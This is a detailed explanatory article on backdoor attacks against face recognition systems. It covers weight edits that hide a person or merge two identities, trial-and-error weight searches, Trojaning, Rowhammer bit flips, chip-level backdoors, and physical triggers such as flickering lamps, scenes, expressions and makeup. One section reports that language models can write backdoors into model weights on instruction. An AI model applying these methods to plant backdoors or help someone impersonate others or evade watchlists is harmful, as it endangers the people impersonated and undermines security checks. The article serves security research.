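Shattering helps someone evade a watchlist or street cameras, and merging helps someone use another person's passport or obtain a false alibi. Because identity is the trigger, the attacker cannot switch the backdoor off. A shattered person would also fail at an automated passport gate that uses the same model, and would have to see an officer. Merging works in both directions, so if a wanted person merges with an unsuspecting passport holder, the holder may set off the watchlist alarm. The one-to-one poisoning attack by Unnervik and colleagues avoids this problem because the impostor passes as the victim only while showing a pattern.

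### Removing what one person's photographs share

To shatter a class, the attacker averages the embeddings of the target's photographs to find the middle of the narrow cone they form, then edits the last layer so that embeddings no longer have any component in that direction. If v is the central direction, with length 1, each embedding x becomes

x′ = x − (x · v) v

This operation is called a projection. Suppose embeddings have three numbers and the target's cone surrounds the third axis. Two photographs of the target have the embeddings (0.3, 0, 0.954) and (0, 0.3, 0.954). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.954 × 0.954, or 0.91, which is a clear match. Setting the third number to 0 leaves (0.3, 0, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0), which are perpendicular, so their similarity is 0. These embeddings are short, but cosine similarity ignores length, so the score now depends entirely on the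 small differences between the photographs.

Another person's cone surrounds the first axis, with photographs at (0.954, 0.3, 0) and (0.954, 0, 0.3). The similarity between these photographs is also 0.91. Removing the third axis changes only the second embedding, which becomes (0.954, 0, 0). The similarity rises slightly to 0.95, so this person's photographs still match.

A three-dimensional example understates how much the edit can scatter the target's embeddings. Removing one axis leaves them in a plane, where they point in all directions around a circle. If they were spread evenly, about 30% of pairs would still be within 53 degrees of each other and would match at a threshold of 0.6. In 511 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

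Zehavi and colleagues derive a formula that covers the target and everyone else. If two embeddings of length 1 have the same component h in the direction that the attacker removes, then

1 − similarity before = (1 − h²) × (1 − similarity after)

For an unrelated person in a 512-dimensional space, h² is 1/512 on average, so a similarity of 0.7 becomes 0.6994, a change that almost never affects a decision. For the target, h² is much larger. If every pair of the target's photographs has a similarity of 0.7, each photograph has an h² of about 0.7, and the formula gives 0.3 = 0.3 × (1 − similarity after). The similarity after the edit is therefore 0, because in this idealised case the photographs resembled each other only along the direction that the attacker removed.

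The attack fits into the last layer because, in most extractors, that layer only multiplies its inputs by a matrix. A projection is also multiplication by a matrix, so the attacker can combine the two into one matrix of the original size. The edited model therefore has no extra parts. The new matrix does have a lower rank, which an inspector can check, but a more careful attacker can disguise it.

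### Removing the difference between two people

To merge two people, the attacker removes the direction in which they differ. Suppose the centres of their cones are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have a similarity of 0. The difference between them is (1, −1, 0). Removing that direction moves both centres to (½, ½, 0), and their similarity becomes 1.

Individual photographs lie some way from the centre, however, and for them the projection alone may not be enough. For example, it moves a photograph of one person at (0.954, 0, 0.3) to (0.477, 0.477, 0.3), and a photograph of the other at (0, 0.954, −0.3) to (0.477, 0.477, −0.3). Their similarity is then 0.67, so they would not match at a threshold of 0.7. The projection shortens the part of each embedding in the first two coordinates, which the two now share, from 0.954 to 0.675. It leaves the third coordinate, where they differ, unchanged,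 so the merged cone is wider than either original cone.

The attacker corrects this by stretching the space by a factor of about √2 in the direction midway between the two people. The embeddings become (0.675, 0.675, 0.3) and (0.675, 0.675, −0.3), and their similarity rises to 0.82. Before the attack, two photographs of the same person at (0.954, 0, 0.3) and (0.954, 0, −0.3) also had a similarity of 0.82, so the edited model scores the two people as if they were the same person.

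The factor of √2 is correct only if the two centres are perpendicular. If their similarity is c, the factor that restores the original length is √(2/(1 + c)). This is 1.29 for c = 0.2, so the embeddings of people who already look somewhat alike need less stretching. An attacker could choose a larger factor to make more pairs match, but stretching also distorts everyone else's embeddings.

### Results on FaceNet

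Zehavi and colleagues tested both backdoors on an open-source version of FaceNet, an extractor design from 2015. It comes with two sets of weights, trained on separate face collections, VGGFace2 and CASIA-WebFace. The targets came from another collection, of celebrity photographs. For each attack, the researchers computed the edit from 90% of a target's photographs and measured success on pairs made from the rest.

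The researchers measured benign accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, the standard test, and on SLLFW, a harder version that keeps the 3,000 pairs of the same person but replaces the other 3,000 with pairs of different people who look alike. For each test, they chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on part of the pairs. Each row below averages 100 attacks of each kind on randomly chosen people.

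| Training data | Test | Accuracy before | After shattering | Shattering success | After merging | Merging success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | Standard | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Standard | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2 | Look-alikes | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Look-alikes | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

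Accuracy fell by at most 0.19 percentage points. Shattering worked in all four settings, but merging did much worse on the look-alike test. That test uses the same attack as the other one but needs a stricter threshold to keep look-alikes apart. The stricter threshold rejects more of the pairs that merging has brought together and a few more of the pairs that shattering has pulled apart.

The threshold in the standard test gives equal weight to false acceptances and false rejections. A border gate limited to one false acceptance in a million needs a much stricter threshold. At such a gate, merging would therefore probably score below 94.82%, while shattering might work even better than in the standard test.

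The researchers also targeted the ten people with the most photographs in the celebrity collection, including Leonardo DiCaprio and Emma Watson. They assumed that face recognition models recognize their faces best, which should make these people especially hard to hide. They shattered each person in a separate copy of the model trained on VGGFace2. Between 97.02% and 98.31% of pairs of the target's photographs failed to match, and accuracy on other people stayed between 99.25% and 99.38%.

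The remaining 2% to 3% of pairs show that real embeddings scatter less evenly than random directions would. Khan and colleagues repeated the attack on FaceNet and found that the angle between two photographs of a shattered person could be anything from 0 to 180 degrees. Photographs with the same pose and lighting probably stay close together because they share more than the person's identity.

To test merging, the researchers picked four pairs of people who look very different, such as Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson. After merging, Freeman and Johansson matched in 98.47% of comparisons, and the other three pairs in at least 98.14%. These rates are higher than the average for random pairs. Choosing people who look different should not make merging much harder, because nearly all cones are perpendicular to one another, so two people who look nothing alike are hardly further apart than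 any other two strangers. By comparison, Zehavi and colleagues put the average success of an earlier weight attack on open-set recognition at only about 37%.

All these tests compared photographs directly, without a camera or an antispoofer, and the photographs used for the edit and the test came from the same collection. A blurred frame from a street camera may lie further from the centre of the cone than another celebrity portrait, but the experiments did not include such frames. They also do not show how few photographs of a target an attacker needs.

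### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker can target more people by repeating the edit on the already edited model. Different attackers could even do this without knowing about each other. Backdoors from poisoning are less likely to coexist, because training a network on new data tends to erase what it learned before.

When Zehavi and colleagues shattered all ten celebrities in one model, success for each person fell by no more than 1.01 percentage points, and the lowest rate was 96.39%. Accuracy on other people dropped from 99.35% to 98.87%, which raised the number of wrong answers in 6,000 pairs from 39 to about 68. A customer who knew the original model's score and repeated the test might notice the drop. Merging all four celebrity pairs in one model lowered accuracy to 98.98%, with success rates between 97.91% and 99.07%.

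Weight surgery suits an attacker with only a few targets, because adding targets makes other people harder to recognise and can weaken the backdoor. Each edit removes a dimension. Removing several directions also removes every combination of them, so anyone whose cone lies near such a combination becomes harder to recognise. When Khan and colleagues went beyond ten targets and merged 40 pairs of people, FaceNet's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 89.8%, a drop any operator would notice. Shattering 40 people reduced accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, but the backdoor became weaker as the number of targets grew, and the model began to match some of the shattered people's photographs again.

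### What FaceNet leaves open

The main experiments use two sets of weights for the same network design, which is more than a decade old. The geometry applies to any feature extractor whose last layer is a plain matrix, but the results also depend on how evenly a model's embeddings fill the space.

In *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025) found that the embeddings of several leading pretrained models lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace, which makes weight surgery less effective. Bowditch names FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace as examples on a personal website. In a hypothetical model whose embeddings used only 50 of their 512 dimensions, ten edits would remove a fifth of the space in use, compared with 2% if the embeddings filled all 512 evenly. A crowded subspace might also explain why Khan and colleagues' shattered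 people began to match again, since scattered embeddings would have less room to spread out.

Bowditch reports that with ArcFace, benign accuracy dropped sharply as the number of backdoors rose, then unexpectedly recovered. Bowditch and colleagues also devised a modified attack that avoids this drop and allows many more backdoors in one model. Newer extractors may therefore limit an attacker who uses the original method for many targets, but they offer little protection against one who modifies it.

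### Making a model forget people for privacy

A developer may have a lawful reason to produce the same effect as a shattered class. Data protection law can give people a right to have their data erased, and someone may want a face recognition system to stop recognising them. Deleting their pictures and retraining is not enough. Öztürk and colleagues at the Idiap Research Institute tested an extractor that had never trained on the 1,000 people they wanted it not to recognise. At a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, it still matched 91.2% of the pairs of photographs showing the same person on separate occasions.

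The developer therefore has to alter the embedding space so that the model fails on the chosen people, as an attacker would. *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (Zakharov, 2025) tested existing methods for making a classifier forget a class. These methods made the model worse at naming the chosen people but left each person's embeddings in a cluster, so a search could still find them. Zakharov instead retrained the extractor with a loss that penalises similarity between the embeddings of photographs of the same chosen person. A "hard" version penalises only each photograph's similarity to the closest other photograph of that person.

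Öztürk and colleagues compared both versions with methods of their own. One, the centroid push, moves a person's embeddings away from their average. Another, the orthonormal frame, assigns each photograph its own target direction, nearly perpendicular to all the others. They used about 80% of each person's photographs for forgetting and the rest for testing. The table gives the share of same-person comparisons that still matched at a false acceptance rate of 0.01%. For the other people, the system averaged several photographs at enrolment, which makes matching easier.

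| Method | Forgotten people, photographs used in forgetting | Forgotten people, new photographs | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 91.2% | 98.8% |
| Dispersion | 16.5% | 21.6% | 97.8% |
| Hard dispersion | 9.7% | 12.8% | 98.0% |
| Centroid push | 42.3% | 48.5% | 97.9% |
| Orthonormal frame | 0.0% | 10.6% | 95.2% |

The centroid push did worst, although it is the method most similar to weight surgery, since both act on the middle of a person's cone of embeddings. Weight surgery only sets the component in the central direction to zero, while the centroid push keeps pushing the embeddings towards the opposite side as their average moves with them.

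The success rates cannot be compared directly with those of weight surgery, because the models, thresholds and numbers of targets differ. The Idiap team retrained the network for 40 passes, using the pictures of all 100,000 people in its original training data to keep recognition of everyone else intact, whereas weight surgery needs only the targets' photographs and a brief calculation. However, nobody has shown that weight surgery could hide 1,000 people in one model.

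Öztürk and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of forgetting. Under weak forgetting, two photographs of the same person score below the threshold but still higher than photographs of two strangers, so someone who can see the scores might link them. Under strong forgetting, their scores are indistinguishable from those of strangers. Only the orthonormal frame came close to strong forgetting, and only when at least one of the two photographs had been used in the forgetting process. Two strangers' embeddings are usually close to perpendicular, so the wide range of angles that Khan and colleagues found suggests that a shattered class is also only weakly forgotten.

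Anyone who knows that several photographs show the same forgotten person can partly undo the forgetting by averaging the photographs' embeddings. With the orthonormal frame, at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the share of comparisons that matched rose from 1% with a single old photograph to 27% with the average embedding of the old photographs. For another of the team's methods, averaging raised the share from 12% to 95%. Zehavi and colleagues compared only single photographs, so it is unclear whether a system that averages several photographs at enrolment would still recognise a shattered person.

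Shattering a class causes the same rejections that deliberate forgetting aims for. The Idiap team describes forgetting as the opposite of a backdoor because a backdoor makes a system accept a comparison it should reject, but this is true only of backdoors that merge classes. One of the team's examples of successful forgetting is a surveillance image that no longer matches the photograph in the person's identity document, which is also a result that a wanted person would want.

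Evidence that someone has altered the model does not prove an attack either. Making a model forget someone also changes other people's scores, and Öztürk and colleagues show that an outsider who knows the original score distribution can detect this without knowing whom the model has forgotten. An investigator who finds a model that cannot match two pictures of one person therefore also needs to find out who changed the model, whether the person in the pictures asked for the change and whether the supplier told its customers.

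It is much harder to explain as a privacy measure why a model nearly always matches two different people to each other. Some forgetting methods cause false matches between forgotten people as a side effect, but at rates far below the 98% that weight surgery achieved for Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson. At a threshold meant to give a false match rate of 0.01%, the rate among the photographs used in forgetting was 1.2% for the hard dispersion and 26.5% for the centroid push.

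## Other ways of changing a model's weights

Weight surgery takes only a short calculation because one person's embeddings lie close together. Other attacks on finished models rely on a search, some retraining or a hardware fault. The crudest one that Zehavi and colleagues mention increases the fixed number that a classifier adds to one answer's score. The classifier then gives that answer more often, including for many ordinary inputs, so the owner soon notices. A usable backdoor has to cause errors only for one face or one trigger.

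*Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations* (Dumford and Scheirer, 2018) tries random changes to a network's weights until one person passes as another. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) computes a trigger that suits the network and then retrains part of it. OneFlip, presented in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), changes one bit in the memory of the machine that runs the model. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) divides the backdoor between the model and the chip.

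| Attack | What the attacker needs besides the weights | What changes | Tested on faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Photographs of the impostor, the victim and many other people | 1% of the first layer's weights at a time | Yes, on an extractor |
| Trojaning attack | None of the original training pictures | The layers after a chosen inner layer | Yes, on a closed-set classifier |
| OneFlip | Some ordinary images and a program on the same machine | One bit | No |
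| HAMLOCK | Some ordinary images and control of the chip's design or manufacture | Up to three neurons, plus two small circuits | No |

### Searching for a change that lets one person pass as another

Dumford and Scheirer consider an intruder who has already broken into the computer that runs a face recognition system. The intruder wants the system to accept their face as a particular employee's, and cannot edit the camera's picture. Merging the intruder's and employee's classes would also achieve this, but the system does not need to accept the employee's face as the intruder's.

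The method is trial and error. The attacker picks a small random set of weights in one layer, adds random amounts to them and tests each altered network on photographs of the impostor, enrolled people and strangers. The attacker discards any network whose accuracy on everyone other than the impostor has fallen by 1.5 percentage points or more. Of the rest, the network that most often accepts the impostor as the victim becomes the starting point for the next round.

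In a trial on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, changes to the first layer worked best. Dumford and Scheirer therefore altered only the first layer of their face extractor, a ResNet-50 trained on VGGFace2. They changed 1% of that layer's weights at a time, or about 94 of the more than 20 million weights in a standard ResNet-50. Larger changes disrupted the network too much, and smaller ones had too little effect.

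The researchers enrolled 500 people by averaging the embeddings of 100 photographs of each person, then ran 300 to 400 trials for each of 150 pairs of impostor and victim. For 38% of the pairs, they found a network that accepted the impostor more than 15% of the time, which they call "plausible". For 15% of the pairs, they found one that did so at least 40% of the time, which they call "successful". A few networks reached 75%. About 200 trials took 12 to 18 hours on GPUs.

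This is the earlier attack whose average success rate Zehavi and colleagues put at about 37%. That figure probably comes from a chart in the original paper that omits pairs with success rates below 15%. If so, the average over all 150 pairs was at most about 23%, because the 38% of pairs shown in the chart averaged 37% and the rest scored no more than 15%. Even a 40% success rate could help an intruder at an unattended door that allows several attempts.

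The screening for unchanged accuracy is not very strict. Each altered network was tested on about 10,000 images, so the limit of 1.5 points permits about 150 additional errors. By comparison, weight surgery targeting one or two people lowered accuracy by at most 0.19 points. The limit also applies only to total accuracy. A network that accepted more strangers could still qualify if it rejected fewer genuine users, though an operator who measures false acceptances separately might notice the change.

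Dumford and Scheirer are confident that an attacker could find settings that work for any pair. Their experiments don't establish this, since 62% of the pairs never reached 15%. However, they fixed the layer and most other settings in advance to save computing time, so an attacker who searched longer might do better.

### Building the trigger around the network

In the Trojaning attack, which *FaceHack* lists as "hijacking neurons", the attacker adapts the trigger to the network. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who downloads a model without its training data, alters it and publishes the result.

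The attacker chooses the trigger's outline, such as a square or a logo, and a neuron in an inner layer with strong connections to the layer before it. An optimisation program then adjusts the colours inside the outline so that the trigger raises the neuron's value as much as possible. In one face recognition example, the value rose from 0 to 107. Retraining then strengthens the link between this neuron and the target's name. Because the trigger already has a strong effect on the neuron, retraining can change the weights less and does less damage to ordinary recognition.

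The attacker also has to replace the missing training pictures. Liu and colleagues start with an average of many faces and adjust it until the network classifies it as a particular person with high confidence. The result rarely looks like that person, but it works as a substitute in training. Each substitute appears twice in the retraining data, once without the trigger, labelled as the person it stands for, and once with the trigger, labelled as the target.

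They tested the attack on VGG-Face, the celebrity classifier that Chen and colleagues had also attacked. The trigger was a coloured logo that covered 7% of the picture. The network gave the target's name to 95.5% of triggered pictures of people it could already name, and to all triggered pictures of strangers. Strangers are probably easier because the network has no strong competing answer for them. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 78.0% to 75.4%, which an owner who knew the original score could detect.

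Liu and colleagues' attack worked better when they built the trigger to excite an inner neuron than when they built it to excite the target's output directly. Under the same conditions, the attack succeeded on 100% of pictures of people the network could name when the trigger excited an inner neuron, but on only 18.7% when it excited the output.

The trigger has to be fairly conspicuous. On people the network could name, a square trigger succeeded 98.8% of the time when opaque and 36.2% when 70% transparent. (One table in the paper also describes the logo as 70% transparent, which is hard to reconcile with its 95.5% success rate.) A trigger that covered 4% of the picture lowered ordinary accuracy by 22.8 points, while one that covered 10% did not lower it and succeeded every time.

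Retraining the face model took less than four hours on a laptop, but generating the substitute pictures took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. The paper's conclusion that the attack takes less than a day therefore doesn't hold for its face recognition example.

These success rates are for a closed-set classifier. Liu and colleagues also used the altered network to compare photographs of strangers, and its accuracy stayed at 91.6%, but they do not report whether two strangers with the trigger would match each other. In another experiment, they planted a backdoor in an early layer of an age-recognition network, then retrained its last two layers to recognise gender. Triggered pictures still produced abnormal results. The backdoor can therefore survive retraining of the output layer, but it is unclear whether enough of it would remain in a face extractor to make two people match.

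### Flipping one bit in a running machine

In OneFlip, the attacker uses a hardware fault called Rowhammer to change the copy of the weights in the memory of the machine running the model. The model's file stays unchanged. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell. A program that accesses one row of cells very rapidly can disturb the charges in the next row, changing a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0.

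Flipping one of a weight's 32 bits can change it from 0.75 to 0.875, 1.5 or 2.5 × 10³⁸, depending on the bit. A change to 0.875 is too small to be useful, and 2.5 × 10³⁸ would break the network. The attacker therefore looks for a weight in the final classification layer that one flip would raise to between 1 and 2, well above most other weights.

The attacker then computes a trigger that greatly increases the signal through this weight. Suppose the signal is normally 0.1 and the trigger raises it to 10. A weight of 1.5 then adds 15 to the score of the attacker's chosen answer, which is usually enough to give it the highest score. Without the trigger, the weight adds only 0.15, so the network behaves almost as before.

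Li and colleagues tested OneFlip on four image datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which show animals and everyday objects, a set of German traffic signs, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of objects. On average, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time and lowered accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. None of the tests involved face recognition.

The attacker must know the weights and be able to run a program on the same machine as the model. The attacker must also move the chosen weight onto a memory cell that flips easily. Li and colleagues found 22,918 such cells on two computers, one with DDR3 memory and one with DDR4. Memory with error correction makes the attack harder, but most consumer machines do not have it. OneFlip works on weights stored at full precision, while *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) presents a one-bit attack on quantised models, which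 are more compact and often used on phones.

Because the model's file stays the same, comparing it with the supplier's original would not reveal the attack. But restarting the machine would normally reload the correct weights, so the attacker would have to repeat the flip.

SecurityWeek illustrated the danger with a hypothetical face recognition system that identifies anyone wearing a certain type of glasses as the company's chief executive. OneFlip in its present form could not do this to an open-set extractor, because an extractor does not output a score for the chief executive that the attacker could raise. The attacker also cannot choose an ordinary pair of glasses as the trigger, because OneFlip has to calculate the trigger pattern.

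A variant might make people with the trigger match one another. Suppose two strangers have perpendicular embeddings of length 1, and the trigger adds 3 to an entry that was 0 in both. Their similarity rises from 0 to 9/10, so one could enrol with the trigger as an accomplice, and the other could then use the trigger to match them. But a trigger this strong might also work on an unmodified extractor, as the FIBA mask does, and the flipped bit would then add little.

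### Dividing the backdoor between the model and the chip

Small devices often run neural networks on custom chips, and device companies rarely design and manufacture every chip themselves. HAMLOCK is an attack by a dishonest chip designer or manufacturer who receives a customer's model to prepare it for the chip. The customer may have either trained the model or downloaded it.

The manufacturer edits up to three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when a trigger appears. These values have little effect on the rest of the model. The manufacturer also adds two small circuits to the chip. One checks the values of the edited neurons, and if they are high enough, the other raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer.

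Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet, but again not on face recognition. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel square edited into the picture. Without the circuits, the altered models gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6% of triggered pictures. With them, the one-neuron version succeeded every time and the three-neuron version 93% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by up to 2.8 points. According to estimates from chip-design software, the circuits would increase the chip's area by no more than about 0.1%.

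A customer who inspects only the model would see it answer correctly even when the trigger is present. Testing the finished device might also miss the backdoor, because the added circuits can stay inactive until the device has processed a set number of images. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, co-author Swarup Bhunia suggests checking the manufactured chip for added circuits and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

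Like OneFlip, HAMLOCK raises the score of one answer, so it would need changes before it could work on an extractor. A circuit could replace the embedding with the victim's, but it would have to store or receive 512 numbers, and the attacker would need to know them. The antispoofer looks like an easier target for both attacks, because it typically chooses between two answers, live and fake. By backdooring the antispoofer, an attacker could get a photograph of an employee with the trigger past the liveness check, and the unaltered extractor would match it as usual. Neither paper tested an antispoofer.

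### Language models that edit weights

Planting a backdoor in a trained model's weights may soon require less expertise. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, November 2026) reported that general-purpose language models can do it from a written instruction, without running the target network or using its training data. All five language models tested succeeded on a small network that reads handwritten digits, and four succeeded on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on a small language model that sorts news articles. The trigger worked every time in the ten edits that succeeded, and at most 3.5% of the time in the five that failed.

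Some successful edits did obvious damage. The CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.5% in the best case and to 69.5% in the worst. Wang and colleagues lack complete records of every attempt, so these counts do not show how often a new request would succeed. All three target models did closed-set classification and none did face recognition, so the study does not show whether a language model could plant a backdoor in an open-set extractor.

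## Triggers other than accessories

A guard can ask visitors to take off glasses or a bandana, so researchers have looked for triggers that a rule against accessories would not stop. These triggers can be in the image file, the room or the face. Their location affects what the attacker must control when using them and what a guard, or an operator reviewing stored pictures, might notice.

### Patches, waves and other edits to the image file

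The simplest digital trigger is a small patch, with the same pixels in the same place in every picture. A faint wave across the whole image is harder to see. It makes the columns of pixels alternately slightly lighter and slightly darker:

x′(i, j) = x(i, j) + Δ · sin(2πfj / m)

Here x(i, j) is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j, m is the number of columns, f is the number of waves across the picture, and Δ is the largest change in brightness. In a picture 224 pixels wide with f = 7, each wave covers 32 columns. With Δ = 10, no pixel changes by more than 10 on the 255-step scale, so a viewer would see faint vertical bands at most.

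In *MakeupAttack*, Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024) compared their own trigger with several digital triggers on closed-set face classifiers. They used 72 pictures of each of 62 people from PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures, and 500 pictures of each of 270 people from VGGFace2, with a poisoning rate of 10%. The ranges below cover three networks.

| Trigger edited into the picture | Labels | Success on PubFig | Success on VGGFace2 |
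|---|---|---|---|
| White square, 8 by 8 pixels | Changed | 100% | 99.5–99.7% |
| Random noise at 20% opacity | Changed | 100% | 100% |
| Slight warping of the whole picture | Changed | 20–27% | 99.7–100% |
| Hidden message, different in each picture | Changed | 11–99% | 100% |
| Faint wave | Correct | 3–16% | 16–100% |
| Faint reflection, as if through glass | Correct | 17–32% | 46–99% |

The white square covers about 0.1% of the picture and almost never fails. The wave performs poorly on most of the networks, probably more because the attack keeps the correct labels than because of the wave itself. Le Roux and colleagues' faint stripes succeeded every time with changed labels but far less reliably with correct ones. A clean-label attacker also has few pictures to poison, since each person accounts for less than 2% of the PubFig set.

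Of the triggers used with changed labels, the two least visible, warping and the hidden message, worked reliably only on the larger dataset. The hidden message also reduced benign accuracy on VGGFace2 from 98–99% to 73–81%, a drop any owner would notice.

To activate a trigger that exists only in the image file, the attacker has to control that file, either by uploading it or by accessing the connection between the camera and the recognition system. A guard at the door would see nothing unusual, because the person in front of the camera carries no trigger. An operator who looked at the stored images could spot a white square but would probably miss a wave pattern.

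Without that access, the attacker has to make a physical copy of the trigger, which is hard to position. Le Roux and colleagues' patch was 15 pixels wide and sat in the bottom right corner of an aligned picture in which the eyes are about 45 pixels apart. Adults' eyes are roughly 6.3 centimetres apart, so each pixel covers about 1.4 millimetres of the face, and the physical copy would be a card about 2 centimetres wide, held beside the chin. A guard would see it. The alignment step uses the position of the eyes, so tilting the head would also move the card to a different part of the picture, which is one reason a real sticky note is less reliable than one pasted digitally.

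A faint pattern may also not survive the camera. *FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on backdoors in face encoders, points out that sensors, compression and motion blur tend to remove fine patterns. An attacker also cannot wear a wave that covers both the face and the wall behind it, but a lamp can produce something similar.

### Coloured light and chosen places

*Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* uses a flickering LED lamp to put coloured stripes into photographs. Many phone cameras have a rolling shutter, which records a picture line by line. If the lamp turns on and off while the camera records the lines, the picture has light and dark stripes. People see steady light because the eye cannot follow flicker above roughly 70 cycles per second.

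If the lamp flickers 300 times a second and the camera reads 75,000 lines a second, one cycle of the lamp spans 250 lines. The stripes also depend on how long each line gathers light. If the exposure lasts 1/100 of a second, every line receives exactly three cycles, and the stripes disappear. With an exposure of 1/200 of a second, each line receives one and a half cycles, so some lines catch more of the bright phase than others. Red, green and blue lamps flickering at different rates produce stripes of different colours.

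The attacker sets up the lamp where the victim will enrol, so the stored photograph contains the stripes. Later the attacker stands under the same kind of light, and the system compares two striped faces. This resembles the FIBA enrolment attack, but the person who enrols is an unsuspecting victim and needs no printed pattern. In one version, the operator retrains a classifier on the new photographs, which plants a backdoor in the weights. In the other, the operator uses a fixed extractor, so the model is unchanged.

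The researchers first added the stripes to existing photographs by computer. An automatic search chose the lamp settings that made the most pairs of strangers match while a face detector could still find the faces. The attacker had up to three attempts. Against a retrained VGG-Face classifier, coloured stripes succeeded 89% of the time on PubFig and 86% on YouTube Aligned Faces. Against an unmodified extractor and two commercial services, they succeeded between 82% and 88% of the time, at thresholds meant to accept one stranger in a thousand. Stripes without colour succeeded only 17% to 65% of the time on the unmodified systems.

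The physical test used two phones and five people, who formed ten pairs. With the lamp half a metre from the phone and up to three attempts, between 10% and 40% of the pairs succeeded. Under ordinary light, none of the pairs matched and every genuine user passed. On one of the phones, the success rate fell to 20% at one metre and to zero at 1.5 metres. The researchers suggest several reasons for the gap between simulation and reality, including sensor noise and coloured stripes that fell in different places than in the simulation.

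A guard would see only a lamp close to the camera. An operator looking at the enrolment photograph would probably see the stripes, but might blame the office lighting, since some fluorescent lamps cause stripes too. In the simulation, the attack still worked fairly often when the lamp flickered at 50 or 60 cycles per second, the frequencies of mains electricity. Ordinary lighting might therefore make two innocent people match by accident. The simulation doesn't measure this risk, because the other lamp settings still came from the attacker's search.

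Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Scenedoor*, use a whole place as the trigger, so that the system identifies anyone who appears there as the attacker's chosen person. To make the poisoned images, they reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from several photographs and blend in faces cut from other pictures. They report that *Scenedoor* outperformed five earlier methods on three face datasets (Celeb-DF, CelebA-HQ and PinsFace). The results come from edited images, because the people in these datasets had never stood in the scene.

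An attacker who uses the background as a trigger needs no equipment during the attack, but must control where the picture is taken. A phone app user can choose the place. At a fixed camera, the background is the same for everyone, so a backdoor triggered by it would identify every visitor as the same person, and people would soon notice.

Cropping is another obstacle to scene triggers, because an aligned face crop contains little besides the face. A scene trigger might work on a network that receives the whole photograph but fail on one that receives only the crop.

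### Expressions, filters and make-up

Sarkar and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger in the face, photo filters and natural expressions, on separate sets of ten celebrities. Such triggers don't depend on the background and aren't limited to one part of the crop.

The filters came from FaceApp, a phone app that can make a face look older, younger, smiling or made up. In the paper's example, they changed 78% to 88% of the pixels, yet the result still looked natural. On a measure of overall visual similarity, the filtered photographs were 94% to 97% similar to the original, compared with only 84% for a photograph with purple sunglasses added.

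They trained a small network from scratch to recognise the ten people and gave it a one-to-one backdoor. For the natural expressions, they used labelled photographs from CelebA, another celebrity dataset, to put an all-to-one backdoor in a larger, pretrained network.

| Trigger | Success at the lower poisoning rate | Success at the higher poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old-age filter | 70% | 85% |
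| Young-age filter | 67% | 95% |
| Make-up filter | 58% | 68% |
| Smile filter | 82% | 89% |
| Natural smile | 70% | 90% |
| Arched eyebrows | 40% | 70% |
| Narrowed eyes | 70% | 60% |
| Slightly open mouth | 30% | 80% |

The poisoning rates were 10% and 15% for the filters, and 33% and 50% for the expressions. Each expression was tested on only ten photographs, so the apparent decline for narrowed eyes comes from a single picture. The exact figures for the filters match fractions such as 9 of 11 and 18 of 19, which suggests that those test sets had fewer than about 20 pictures each. These results show that a network can learn such triggers, but provide little evidence about which one works best.

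The expressions are real, unlike the filters, but no volunteer tested the backdoor by smiling at a camera. An attacker at a border gate would control the trigger completely, and a guard would see an ordinary smile. But innocent travellers who smile could also set off the backdoor. For the expression attack, Sarkar and colleagues trained the network to recognise people from expressionless faces and labelled the faces with the trigger expression as the target. Their measure of benign accuracy therefore leaves out the people who would set off the backdoor by accident. If 1,000 travellers a day used the gate, one in 20 of them smiled, and the trigger worked 90% of the time, the system would mistake 45 innocent people a day for the target.

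*Embedding Backdoors as the Facial Features* (2020) also addresses places that ban accessories. Its attack, BHF2, disguises the trigger as part of the face. Sun and colleagues describe the trigger as specially designed marks on the eyebrows or beard. The attacker needs no knowledge of the target system. The best results on DeepID, one of the networks from the 2017 glasses experiments, were a 100% attack success rate and a 0.01% drop in accuracy on ordinary pictures. The paper's abstract mentions no test with marks on a live person's face.

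*FIDA* reports more detailed results for similar triggers. Its attacker takes a finished encoder and trains it further. A program located the eyebrows, lips, eyes and jaw in each picture and drew the trigger there. When a customer used the encoder to classify people by race, thicker eyebrows produced the attacker's answer 99.8% of the time, red lips 98.7%, drawn glasses 96.1% and a drawn beard 81.9%. The beard probably did worst because it covers a larger area that varies more between faces.

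Most of these tests concern race, emotion and age, which are closed-set tasks. In a search for similar faces, the altered encoder ranked someone from the attacker's chosen group first for 56% of triggered pictures, compared with 12% for the clean encoder. This is weak evidence that an attacker could impersonate one employee in a modern system, because the target was a group and even the clean encoder ranked the right person first only 51% of the time.

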